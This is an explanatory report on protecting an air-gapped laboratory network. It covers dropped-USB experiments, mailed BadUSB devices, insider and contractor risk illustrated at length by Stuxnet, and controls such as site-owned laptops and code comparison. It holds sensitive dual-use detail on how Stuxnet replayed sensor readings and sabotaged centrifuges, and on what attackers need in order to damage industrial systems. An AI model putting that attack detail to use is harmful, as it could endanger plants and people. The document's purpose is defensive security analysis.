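Combining transfers gives staff this benefit only if the malware comes from the outside computer that writes the drive. In that case, one weekly drive exposes the laboratory less often than seven daily ones. If the malware is already inside the files, combining them does not reduce the total risk. Six files that each carry a 0.1% risk make one transfer with a risk of about 0.6%, and the yearly total stays at 30%. To lower that total, staff would have to bring in fewer files or get them from safer sources.

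The transfers may not be independent either. If the computer that prepares the drives becomes infected, every later drive may carry the same malware. For a given average risk, this clustering makes the chance of at least one infection in a year lower than in the table, but years with an infection have many infected drives instead of one.

The 0.01% column assumes that the controls catch nine infections in ten, but a more intelligent attacker could write malware to pass those particular controls, which could push the laboratory's figure back towards 0.1% or well above it. The attacker has less influence over how often staff carry something in, so reducing transfers is a more reliable protection than improving the scanner. Some of those transfers may be habit. When the Pentagon eased its ban, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney told Garamone that some commanders might continue without drives because their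 people had found other workable ways to move data.

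## Reducing the chance that people plug in an attacker's drive

The controls on drives work best for drives that staff mean to use. An attacker can also post a drive to an employee or have someone leave one in the car park. In several experiments where researchers left drives for people to find, some people plugged them in, though the share who did so varied widely.

### The Illinois experiment

The best-documented test took place at the University of Illinois in April 2015. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes how eight students dropped 297 drives at 30 places on campus while pretending to tie their shoelaces. The files on the drives were named like ordinary documents and photographs but were web pages that ran no code, each containing an image stored on the researchers' server. When somebody opened one on a computer with an internet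 connection, the computer fetched the image and the server recorded the request.

Finders opened at least one file on 135 drives (45%). By the end of the week, 290 drives (98%) were gone from where the students had left them, so the paper gives the success rate as 45–98%. Only the lower figure was measured, because the upper one assumes that everyone who took a drive plugged it in. Some people clearly didn't. Finders returned 54 drives, 36 of which showed no sign of use, and leaving out those 36 lowers the upper figure to about 86%.

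The first finder opened a file less than six minutes after the drop, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Students didn't begin posting about the drives on Facebook and Reddit until the second day, and IT workers then told people not to plug them in. An employer who hears about such drives the next morning is probably too late to stop most of the people who will open one.

Tempting labels made little difference. Finders opened 50% of the drives marked "confidential" or "final exam solutions", compared with 45% of plain drives and 53% of drives attached to keys, and these differences could be due to chance. A return address seemed to lower the rate to 29%, but that result also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.10). Location had no detectable effect either. Finders opened 53% of the drives left in car parks and 41% of those left in hallways.

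Of the 62 finders who answered a survey, 42 said they wanted to return the drive and 11 said they were curious. They had just learned that they had been tricked, which gave them a reason to choose the more flattering answer. For drives made to look like someone's personal property, the researchers could analyse what 33 finders opened first. Of these, 14 opened the owner's CV, but 13 opened the holiday photographs.

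Some of the finders' precautions would be dangerous at an isolated site. Most finders took none, but five used a computer they were willing to lose, including one who had "sacrificed a university computer". A few connected the drive to an offline computer. Tischer and colleagues consider this reasonable, and it is for a student with an old laptop, but an employee at the invented laboratory who reasoned the same way might choose one of the 60 isolated computers because it has no internet connection. The experiment could not have detected that, since its files reported back over the internet.

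### How far other tests agree

The most quoted figures come from a 2011 test in which US Department of Homeland Security staff left drives and discs in the car parks of government buildings and contractors. *Human Errors, Idiocy Fuel Hacking* (Edwards, Kharif and Riley, 2011) reported that 60% of the people who picked one up plugged it into an office computer, and that an official logo raised this to 90%. It gave neither the number of drives nor the method. Sean McGurk, whose figures on hidden links came from the same period, promised a full report that year, but five years later Tischer and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed research on the subject. The 60% figure also changed as it spread. Route Fifty's *Found thumb drives* (2011) gives it as the share of all the devices planted, which would be a much stronger result, but neither version is a sound basis for a decision.

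CompTIA's *Cyber Secure*, a white paper from an IT industry association, describes a 2015 test in which a research team left 200 drives in airports, coffee shops and public squares in four American cities. The test counted only finders who opened a text file and then clicked a link or wrote to an email address, so it missed anyone who opened the file and stopped there. CompTIA calls the finders "employees" in its headline, although the drives were left in public places.

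At least three later tests have been reported. *Lost and found* (Hockenbarger, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller version of the Illinois test at Washburn University. *Is this your USB?* (2025) covers drops at a large university, two government agencies and a non-governmental organisation. In Luxembourg, the security association Clusil scattered red drives around the country in summer 2025. Paperjam's *The red USB key* reports that finders opened the first within 30 minutes and another after 133 days, so a dropped drive can remain a risk for months.

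| Test | Drives left | Share used | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2011 | not given | 60% of those picked up | plugging in, method not given |
| Tischer and colleagues | 297 | 45% | opening any file |
| CompTIA | 200 | 17% | opening a file, then clicking or emailing |
| Hockenbarger and colleagues | 119 | 23–33% | opening a disguised link |
| *Is this your USB?* | 235 | 8.5% | activating a harmless tracking file |
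| Paperjam, on Clusil | 240 | 16% | opening one particular file |

The Luxembourg figure is a little uncertain, because the summary of BSidesLuxembourg's talk *Spreading malware with USB keys* (2026), which seems to cover the same experiment, gives 250 drives and about 20%.

Every later test found a lower rate than the Illinois test. People may have grown more careful since 2015, or students on a campus may be an easy target, but the tests don't show which explanation is right. The 8.5% rate is arguably the closest guide for an employer because the sample included government workplaces, but it is based on only 20 drives across four organisations.

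### From the car park to the isolated network

Most people who find a drive presumably open it on an ordinary connected computer, at home or in the office, so the malware still has to get from there to the isolated network. The employee might later carry the same drive inside, or malware on the office computer could copy itself onto another drive that is about to go in, as Agent.BTZ did. USB worms are still in circulation. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that had been active since February 2026.

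Suppose an attacker leaves 20 drives around the laboratory, finders open 45% of them, and 2% of the opened drives lead to someone later carrying malware inside. The 2% is invented, and none of these experiments measured anything like it. Each drive then has a 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.9% chance of getting malware in. If the drives are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.991^20, or about 17%.

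Persuasion is unlikely to prevent the first step, in which someone opens a drive. At an opening rate of 45%, somebody will almost certainly open at least one of the 20 drives, and even at 8.5% the chance is 83%. Training that halved the 45% rate would lower the overall chance to about 9%. The owner has more control over the second step. If blocked ports and a strict import procedure cut its chance from 2% to 0.2%, the overall chance falls to 1.8%, even if people still open 45% of the drives.

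An attacker who leaves many drives also risks discovery. One Luxembourg organisation found several of Clusil's identical drives on its site. In less than 45 minutes, it had called an emergency meeting, warned its staff, copied the contents in a secure environment and locked the drives in a safe. A careful attacker might therefore prefer a single drive, sent to someone likely to use it.

### Drives that act as keyboards, and drives in the post

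In 2014 Nohl and colleagues showed that an attacker can reprogram a USB drive's firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive. The altered drive can then present itself to the computer as a keyboard or a network adapter, as Tischer and colleagues recount. Security specialists call this BadUSB. A computer normally accepts a keyboard automatically, so the device can enter commands as if the employee were typing them.

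Several of the usual controls don't stop a drive whose firmware makes it act as a keyboard. Turning off autorun has no effect, because the computer treats the drive's input as typing. File scanners don't examine the firmware, and wiping the files doesn't change it. Blocking the port does help, as does a rule that staff never connect a device of unknown origin, even to look at it. A disc has no electronics of its own and can't act as a keyboard, which is another reason to prefer discs for transfers.

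Criminals have posted such devices to their victims. The FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) describes packages that one group sent to the American defence industry, each with a fraudulent thank-you letter, a counterfeit gift card and a USB device. Transport and insurance companies received them too, according to The Record. UCLA's *The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* adds that earlier parcels sometimes included a teddy bear, and that the group addressed them to staff in human resources, IT or management.

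These devices typed commands that made the computer download malware. The download would fail on an isolated computer, but a device can also carry its own malware.

For a distant attacker, posting a drive is easier than finding somebody to leave one in a car park. The attacker needs only an address and a believable reason for sending the parcel, and could make the reason more convincing with better research and writing. The laboratory could have one person open all parcels away from the isolated network and set aside any device that nobody ordered. If a parcel appears to come from a known supplier, staff should ring the supplier on a number they already have.

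### Training and penalties

Hockenbarger and colleagues thought staff training at Washburn was effective because many staff immediately returned the drives they found. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and one office opened two of the four drives it found before asking the IT department about them. The researchers suggested that future research test training by dropping drives before and after an information campaign.

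Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't stop everyone from opening a drive they find. One of the people who opened a Luxembourg drive was an analyst at a security operations centre, whose job is to spot attacks. He sent his manager a photograph of the drive, then opened it without waiting for instructions. In a survey at a 2013 security conference, 78% of 300 IT professionals admitted to having plugged in a drive they had found, according to IT Business Edge. The survey gives little reason to think experts are immune, though it doesn't show how often they did this or what precautions they took.

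The closest large study of training is about phishing, the use of deceptive emails to make people click a link or give up a password. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that simulated phishing combined with voluntary training made a company's employees more likely to fall for later emails. The exercises may have given them a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. This finding may not apply to drives or to compulsory training. More encouragingly, the study also found that enough employees kept reporting suspicious emails over a long period for the reports to be useful.

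It is probably better to train staff to report unknown drives, since they need to remember only to hand a drive in unopened and where to take it. At Washburn, finders handed in 57 of the 119 drives during the experiment, and 48 of those had no recorded clicks. The laboratory should also tell staff that an isolated computer is the worst place to test a drive.

Penalties can discourage people from reporting that they plugged in a drive. If staff at the Washburn office had expected punishment for opening two drives, they might never have called the IT department. An employee who admits a mistake within minutes gives the owner a chance to disconnect the computer and check every drive that has been plugged into it. Penalties are better reserved for people who conceal an incident or deliberately remove a port lock.

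### Issued drives, locked ports and an easier route

Issuing drives to staff gives them less reason to use a found or personal one, but it also makes everyone depend on whoever buys the drives. Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force received eight USB drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) reports, citing the newspaper Nikkei, that investigators later found the same malware on six of them. The drives had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The army required staff to scan external drives on receipt and during use, but the infection lasted almost a year, until a soldier reported a slow computer.

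Locked ports don't depend on anyone's judgement. Schneier (2012), in *Dropped USB Sticks in Parking Lot as Actual Attack Vector*, argues that the problem is that computers will run a drive's software, not that people plug drives in. This seems right for an isolated network, because the owner can't choose who finds a drive but can decide which of the 60 computers will physically accept one.

The evidence partly supports the objection that people will break any rule that stops them from doing their work. In CompTIA's survey of 1,200 American employees, 58% used USB drives to move files between devices. *User, Usage and Usability*, a review of research on security and human behaviour, cites several studies that attribute poor security habits partly to the security measures themselves. A locked port is harder to ignore than a written rule, but an engineer with a stopped machine and an urgent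 file will look for a way round it, and a colleague with the key may help.

An easier official route reduces that pressure, though it may also encourage staff to bring in more files. In a rough calculation from the laboratory's earlier figures, checking all 360 yearly inbound transfers, at a risk of 0.01% each, gave a 3.5% yearly chance of infection. If slow checks led staff to bypass them for one transfer in five, at the original risk of 0.1%, the yearly chance would rise to 9.6%. If a faster service led staff to make 20% more transfers, all of them checked, the chance would be 4.2%. The laboratory could make nearly three times the original 360 transfers, all checked, before the yearly chance reached 9.6%.

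This comparison assumes that the checks work, but a more intelligent attacker might get past them. The laboratory should therefore shorten the wait for each file without raising the limit on how many files come in. It could keep someone on duty at the import computer during working hours and record how long each request takes. If people regularly wait two days for a file they need that afternoon, some of them are probably already bringing files in another way.

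## Guarding against insiders and contractors: the Stuxnet case

Locked ports and a quick import service reduce the risk from employees who need a file, but a contractor who services a machine is allowed to connect to it, often with a laptop that was on another customer's network the week before. Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of attackers exploiting such access. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware in June 2010, but *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025), testimony to the US Congress by a journalist who wrote a book on the case, dates the first infection at Natanz to late 2007. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

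### The centrifuges and the two payloads

The Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which separate the isotope needed for fission from the rest. At the time, it used the IR-1, an obsolete centrifuge design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Pipes linked 164 centrifuges into a cascade of 15 stages, and Siemens industrial controllers ran the valves and motors.

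Iran's centrifuges kept breaking, so it built a protection system that let a cascade keep running without the broken ones. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves closed and cut it off. If the system cut off several in one stage, the gas pressure rose in the others, and an exhaust valve opened to relieve the pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the most detailed public analysis of the attack, explains how the earlier of Stuxnet's two payloads used this system to attack the centrifuges.

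The payload sat on the controller, between the sensors and the plant's own program, and usually passed every signal through unchanged. When it detected a particular combination of conditions, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the plant's program and the operators' screens both showed normal operation. Meanwhile it closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Langner thinks the payload also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so the devices controlling the exhaust valves read high pressure as normal and never opened them.

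The payload monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped the pressure from rising far enough to solidify the gas, which would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges on each infected controller. Langner infers that its designers wanted the rotors to wear out early and break later, when engineers would blame the machines. Zetter gives different timings, in which the payload recorded for 30 days and then kept the valves closed for up to two hours, or less if the pressure reached five times its normal level.

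The later payload, which appeared in 2009, attacked the motors and was much simpler. The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the payload ordered 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes. In its next run, about a month later, it ordered 120 rpm and then a return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes altogether. The higher speed is about the most that an aluminium IR-1 rotor can withstand, and slowing down takes a rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and may crack. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, doubt that the rotors reached either speed, because the motors may have responded too slowly. In the second run, the rotors may have slowed by less than 12,000 rpm before the payload ordered them back to normal speed.

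Zetter told Congress that both payloads replayed recorded readings. Langner found the replay only in the code of the overpressure attack. The later payload suspended the plant's program for up to an hour, and any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last figure in the controller's memory. Rotor speed doesn't normally change, so a frozen figure would have looked right. Langner's version is more convincing because it explains why this cruder method was enough.

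### How it got in

Controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, that runs the manufacturer's software. Both versions of Stuxnet reached the controllers through these computers.

The early version could not spread by itself. Somebody had to install it on an engineering computer, or an engineer had to open an infected project file, which holds a controller's program and settings. According to Langner, the malware looked like a genuine Siemens project except that the copyright notice and licence terms were missing. An unidentified person submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and antivirus companies took six years to identify it as malware.

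The later version copied itself across local networks and onto USB drives, and could infect computers that had no Siemens software. It used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner suspects that the attackers could no longer infect authorised people's computers directly, or that contractors they couldn't reach had worked on the motor controllers.

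Each copy of the later version carried a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and traced about 12,000 infections back to 10 initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* describes two years of work to identify them, mainly from the network names in the samples.

| Organisation, as identified by Kaspersky | Initial infections | When |
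|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic Engineering | 2 | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | 3 | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | 1 | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | 1 | July 2009 |
| Kala Electric | 3 | May 2010 |

Three of the five worked in industrial automation, and Kaspersky thinks Kala Electric probably developed the IR-1. The names are well-founded guesses, but how the malware reached the five is less clear. At Kala, according to Symantec, somebody put the same infected drive into three computers. At Foolad, the infection came only 12 hours after the attackers had built that version, which Kaspersky thinks was too soon for someone to have carried in a drive. Symantec warns, however, that time zones and wrongly set clocks could distort these times, and an error of a few hours would be large relative to a 12-hour gap.

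No published record traces the malware from any of the five into the control systems at Natanz. Langner argues that contractors unknowingly carried it in on laptops and USB drives. Their security was worse than the plant's, but they were authorized to connect to its most critical machines.

Contractors probably also spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz by taking infected laptops to other customers, such as cement plants, whose networks had remote connections to further sites. Kaspersky traces one such step, on 24 April 2010, from Behpajooh to what was probably a large steel company. Langner rejects the popular story that an engineer's laptop caught the worm from an infected controller at Natanz and released it when he next went online, because the controllers held only the payload, without the part that infects computers. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers,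 roughly 60% of them in Iran.

The attackers had little control over Stuxnet once it was released. The sabotage code ran without outside instructions, though infected computers with an internet connection reported to the attackers' servers until Iran blocked the traffic in August 2010. Langner found no way in the code for them to call off the attack on a controller that was already infected.

### Rival accounts of the courier

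The early version needed a person to deliver it, and journalists have given two accounts of who that was. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the American and Israeli intelligence services asked the Dutch service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic from a front company.

NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds details from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The AIVD set up two companies, with Iranian employees, references and a history of completed jobs. The first never got into the plant because something about its setup made the Iranians suspicious. The second installed peripheral equipment, and its engineer entered the plant several times. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans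 and Israelis used it to adapt the malware. Around September 2007, he brought the malware in on a USB stick. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel* leaves open whether he installed it himself or infected a plant engineer's computer.

In January 2024 de Volkskrant reported that the courier was a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer based in Dubai, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*. The newspaper had investigated for two years, and its sources included 19 people from the Dutch intelligence services. The AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. One source said that the malware came in on a water pump that he installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry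 a copy of Stuxnet. The objection is sound if the source meant the pump itself, since the malware had to run on a Windows computer. Van Sabben may have brought the malware on a laptop or drive when he came to install the pump, but no source has said so.

The two accounts are not independent, because Huib Modderkolk, who wrote for de Volkskrant, worked on both. The second therefore looks more like a correction of the first than a rival to it. Sources disagree even on simple facts, such as when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek reports that it was two weeks after the attack, and DutchNews.nl two years after. The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of it. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024), a parliamentary record, contains the interior minister's reply that secrecy law ruled out any comment on alleged Dutch involvement. Erasmus School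 of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* points out that the courier may not have known what he was carrying.

In both accounts, the courier was a tradesman with a genuine job that did not involve the control software. Whichever account is right, a site that watched only its programmers would have let him past.

According to the 2024 investigation, Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the operation, told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost between 1 and 2 billion dollars to develop. Two well-known malware specialists, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted this. Symantec estimated that the version it studied took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Even at a generous million dollars a year each, ten developers would cost 5 million dollars for six months, or half a percent of Hayden's lower figure. If his figure is right, it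 must also include the spying, the front companies and the test equipment.

### What the designers had to know and test

Every plant configures its controllers differently, so the attackers needed the design documents for this one. Symantec suggests that an insider stole them or that earlier malware copied them. Langner worked out much of the layout from footage that Iran had released, but the footage didn't show everything the designers knew. Before attacking the motors, the later payload checked for enough frequency converters (the devices that set motor speed) from two particular makers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had these converters. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected the plant, said the agency didn't know which converters it used, so if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about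 its equipment than the inspectors did.

The attackers also had to test the malware. Langner argues from the code that they must have had a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, cited intelligence and military experts who described Israel's Dimona nuclear complex as a testing ground for the operation. Dimona had centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's, according to the passages quoted in Globes' *NY Times*. The experts are anonymous, but their claim is consistent with Langner's independent analysis.

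All this preparation made the overpressure payload fragile. Langner thinks that a single oversight, or any change to the plant's configuration, could have left it with no effect or crashed the controller and exposed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made that payload useless. The later payload would not have attacked a cascade with too few of the right converters. Albright and colleagues suggest this as one reason another part of the plant showed no obvious damage.

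Attackers other than a state with a uranium laboratory could also do this sort of thing. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack, and an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can avoid that expense. Power stations and chemical plants also use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a good deal about the others.

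### How much damage it did

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage, 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues, who compared the nuclear agency's quarterly inspection reports and concluded that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed, the most up to then. By February 2010, 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, containing 1,804 centrifuges, were disconnected, though not necessarily broken.

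IR-1s also broke down in normal use. Officials close to the agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, or about 220 in three months for a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 in roughly that time is well above normal, but a batch of badly made parts could also explain it. Albright and colleagues thought this less likely because the section had run for a long time before it failed. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but said questions remained. Langner is more cautious and notes that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected.

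Other estimates are higher. Globes quotes the New York Times as saying the worm seemed to have wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, and The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts the number at around 2,000. Iranian officials reported much less damage. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of the atomic energy organisation said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

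The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the winter when the centrifuges failed, although later in 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas to get the same amount. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years. These figures all concern the later payload, and there is no comparable evidence that the overpressure attack broke anything.

### Screening contractors before they arrive

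Langner is scathing about people who recommend air gaps as the remedy for Stuxnet, since the attackers got across one. He is right that the air gap was not enough, but it did force the attackers to spend about three years, from the request in 2004 to the delivery in 2007, finding someone who could enter the site. The owner of an isolated network can make such a person harder to find.

Checking a contractor's background is worth doing. The Iranians turned away the first front company, but the second passed. A more intelligent attacker could invent a better history for a company or deceive an honest contractor. The rest of the procedure should therefore work even if the person admitted is a spy or is unknowingly carrying something harmful.

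The owner should issue a work order for each visit by a contractor, whether a programmer, a plumber or an electrician. The order should name the machine, the task and every device or file the contractor needs. Contractors should get only the drawings for the machine they are working on, because the engineer in the 2019 account collected information for months before he delivered anything.

### Laptops that stay on site

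The contractor should leave their own laptop outside and work on an engineering laptop that the owner has bought. The owner installs the manufacturer's software on it, uses it only on the isolated network and locks it up between visits.

At Natanz this would have blocked the route that Langner describes, in which a contractor takes the same laptop to a cement plant one week and to the centrifuges the next. It would also have stopped the early version if the courier carried it on his own laptop. If a supplier objects that its diagnostic software runs only on its own machines, the owner can ask it to leave one on site permanently.

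A site laptop doesn't help if the contractor opens an infected project file on it, because the laptop then becomes infected and stays at the plant. Scanning would not have caught the early version of Stuxnet, which went undetected on the scanning service for six years. For small changes, the contractor can write down the new settings and a site engineer can type them into the plant's own copy of the project. This takes a few minutes for a valve timing but is impractical for a whole new program.

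A new program should be tested on a spare controller before it is installed in the plant. This helps find mistakes but is unlikely to reveal a payload like Stuxnet's, which did nothing unless it detected the equipment it targeted.

### Supervision and two-person rules

Someone from the site should stay with the contractor throughout and stop any work that isn't on the order. A supervisor at Natanz would have had a fair chance of catching a mechanic who sat down at an engineering computer, or a technician who produced a USB stick that nobody had asked for. The supervisor has to understand the work, because a guard watching a man type on a laptop can't tell whether he is doing what was ordered. But even an expert would have seen nothing wrong when an engineer opened an infected project file as part of the ordered work.

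Suppose contractors service the hypothetical laboratory's cooling system twice a month, making 24 visits a year in addition to its 420 transfers. Supervising them for four hours per visit would take 96 hours a year, a small burden compared with rebuilding the network.

A two-person rule applies the same idea to employees. Nobody may change a controller's program or open a locked cabinet alone, and either person can stop the other. The rule would have obstructed a single recruited insider at Natanz, but it would not have helped against honest contractors with infected laptops, because two people could approve a laptop without knowing it was infected.

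The owner should choose the pairs at random. Suppose 20 people at the laboratory may make such changes and an attacker has recruited two of them. If staff pick their own partners, those two can work together whenever they like. With random assignment, there are 190 possible pairs, so the chance that the two recruits get a given job together is about 0.5%. The chance that they get at least one of 24 jobs in a year is about 12%. That is still too high, so a third person should also check important changes later.

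Instead of recruiting anyone, a more intelligent attacker could forge a work order that both members of the pair would believe and carry out. Staff should confirm an unexpected order face to face with the person who supposedly issued it.

### Comparing the controller's code with a trusted copy

Both payloads added code to the controllers, but an infected engineering computer removed that code from whatever it displayed. The engineers at Natanz may well have compared the controllers' code with the original program, but they would have found no difference. According to Zetter, if they wiped a controller and loaded a fresh program, the infected computer inserted the malicious code again during the transfer.

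The comparison therefore needs a separate computer that connects to the working network only to read controllers. The owner saves each controller's program on a write-once disc when first accepting the system. After every authorised change, two people check what has changed and save a new copy. Once a month, and after each contractor's visit, someone uses the separate computer to read each controller's program and compare it with the saved copy. Any difference that no work order explains counts as an intrusion until somebody proves otherwise.

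Monthly checks would probably have caught the speed attack after only one or two runs. Langner adds that engineers could have removed the infection permanently by reloading the controllers from clean computers, and could have told whether a computer was clean by searching for one file name. That search works only if somebody already knows the name.

The comparison can still miss an infection. If the owner makes the trusted copy after the infection, it will match the program on the controller. The check also depends on the controller returning the program it is running, and a more intelligent attacker could probably write a payload that returns the original instead. For the most dangerous machines, the owner could swap in a spare controller, loaded from the disc, and take the old one away for examination. Some payloads don't touch a controller. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed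 to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) describes malware that corrupted calculations instead.

### Measuring the machinery directly

The remaining check is to look at the machine itself. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) criticises witnesses at the congressional hearing for discussing only network security, although Stuxnet worked by changing the controllers' logic and faking process signals. A pressure gauge with its own dial, or a vibration sensor wired to its own display, bypasses the controller, so malware there can't change the reading. An attacker without physical access would have to get someone to tamper with the instrument by hand.

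At Natanz, such a gauge would have shown the pressure climbing while the screens repeated the same 21 seconds of readings. Staff might have noticed the speed attack even without a gauge. Langner points out that 164 centrifuges slowing down and starting up again noticeably change the noise, and that experienced staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

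## Limiting what outsiders can learn and test

Stuxnet's designers had insiders at Natanz and their own centrifuges to practise on. An attacker with neither has to work out from a distance how the plant operates. Greater reasoning ability helps only up to a point, because the attacker cannot infer facts without any evidence for them.

An outsider who reads the manual for a pump controller can deduce how the pump responds to each command. They can't learn from it which of the laboratory's controllers runs the cooling pump, whether the electrician wired the temperature alarm to input 3 or input 7, or whether the night shift habitually silences it. These details are hard to deduce because people settled them on the spot, often for no particular reason. The outsider would also need them to build a copy of the cooling system on which to rehearse the attack.

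### Twenty settings

Suppose an attack on the cooling system works only if the attacker has 20 settings right, and each setting independently takes one of two equally likely values. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible configurations, so a payload written for one of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the system, regardless of the attacker's skill. Each setting the attacker learns halves the number of possible configurations.

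Few real settings are as unpredictable as a coin toss, though. Engineers leave many at the manufacturer's defaults, and an attacker who could guess each setting with 90% accuracy would get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% accuracy, the figure is 82%. Greater intelligence helps an attacker most here, by making people's habits easier to predict. An attack may also depend on only a few settings. Five settings with two options each have 32 possible configurations, and one payload could carry code for all of them.

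Whether the attacker can test a guess matters just as much. An attacker with a copy of the system might use a computer to try about a million configurations in a few minutes. If each guess instead has to go in with one of the laboratory's 360 yearly inbound transfers, trying them all takes about 2,900 years. Malware that reads the settings itself once inside avoids this limit, but then has to interpret them without help.

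Gauss, a piece of espionage malware that Kaspersky found in 2012, mostly on computers in Lebanon, used the same limit against defenders. It carried an encrypted payload but not the key. On each computer it reached, Gauss combined the names of certain folders, scrambled the result 10,000 times and compared it with a stored value. If the two matched, Gauss derived the key from the same names, so renaming one folder might have kept the payload locked permanently. Kaspersky's analysts had the whole program and could test guesses as fast as their computers allowed, but they tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. Gauss's makers must have known the folder names beforehand, so someone had probably already seen what was on the target computer.

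### Two attacks that misfired

In December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride cut power at a transmission substation in Kyiv. It was the first malware to attack an electric grid semi-autonomously, but Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done. The blackout was brief, while a more manual attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier caused outages of up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek.

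The attackers seem to have wanted much more than a blackout. Their malware opened circuit breakers, then wiped files to slow the recovery. It also included a tool for disabling Siemens protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Dragos, the industrial security company where Joe Slowik worked, concludes that the blackout was only a first step towards destroying equipment. Slowik inferred this from the tools and the order in which the attackers used them, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*.

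Industroyer's relay tool failed because a programming mistake reversed the byte order of the relays' network addresses, so its messages never reached them. The attackers had found the right addresses, and testing the tool on a single relay would have exposed the mistake. This is evidence that untested attacks fail, but not that the attackers lacked information about the site. A more intelligent attacker would be less likely to make the same mistake.

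The Triton malware, used against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, is a closer fit. The attackers reached an engineering computer remotely and tried to load their own code into the plant's safety controllers, which shut the process down if a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In August the controllers' redundant processors compared their programs, found a mismatch and shut the plant down safely, which led to the investigation that uncovered the malware. The security company FireEye investigated and thought the attackers had built and tested the tool beforehand, since they used it soon after getting in. If so, they had practised on the right product and still failed at the real plant. The published accounts don't establish whether something specific to that plant caused the mismatch.

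Neither network was behind an air gap. Both groups could explore the networks over a live connection before they acted, yet their attacks still did not work as intended. An attacker who has to send in finished code on a drive cannot explore the network this way first.

### What it takes to flood a tank

*On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) argues that breaking into industrial equipment is much easier than making it do specific damage unnoticed. To do such damage unnoticed, an attacker needs what the paper calls process comprehension, an understanding of the parts and characteristics of a system that keep it working safely.

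They demonstrated this on a small test plant with two water tanks, built from ordinary Siemens and Schneider equipment. They aimed to overfill the second tank without alerting the operators. First they had to freeze the water level shown on the local operator's screen. A remote monitoring unit had its own sensor on the first tank, so they had to take that offline as well. They had to do both before they could keep automatic mode off, start the right pump and open the right valve. Ready-made tools carried out much of the attack, but only after the researchers had specified which values to change.

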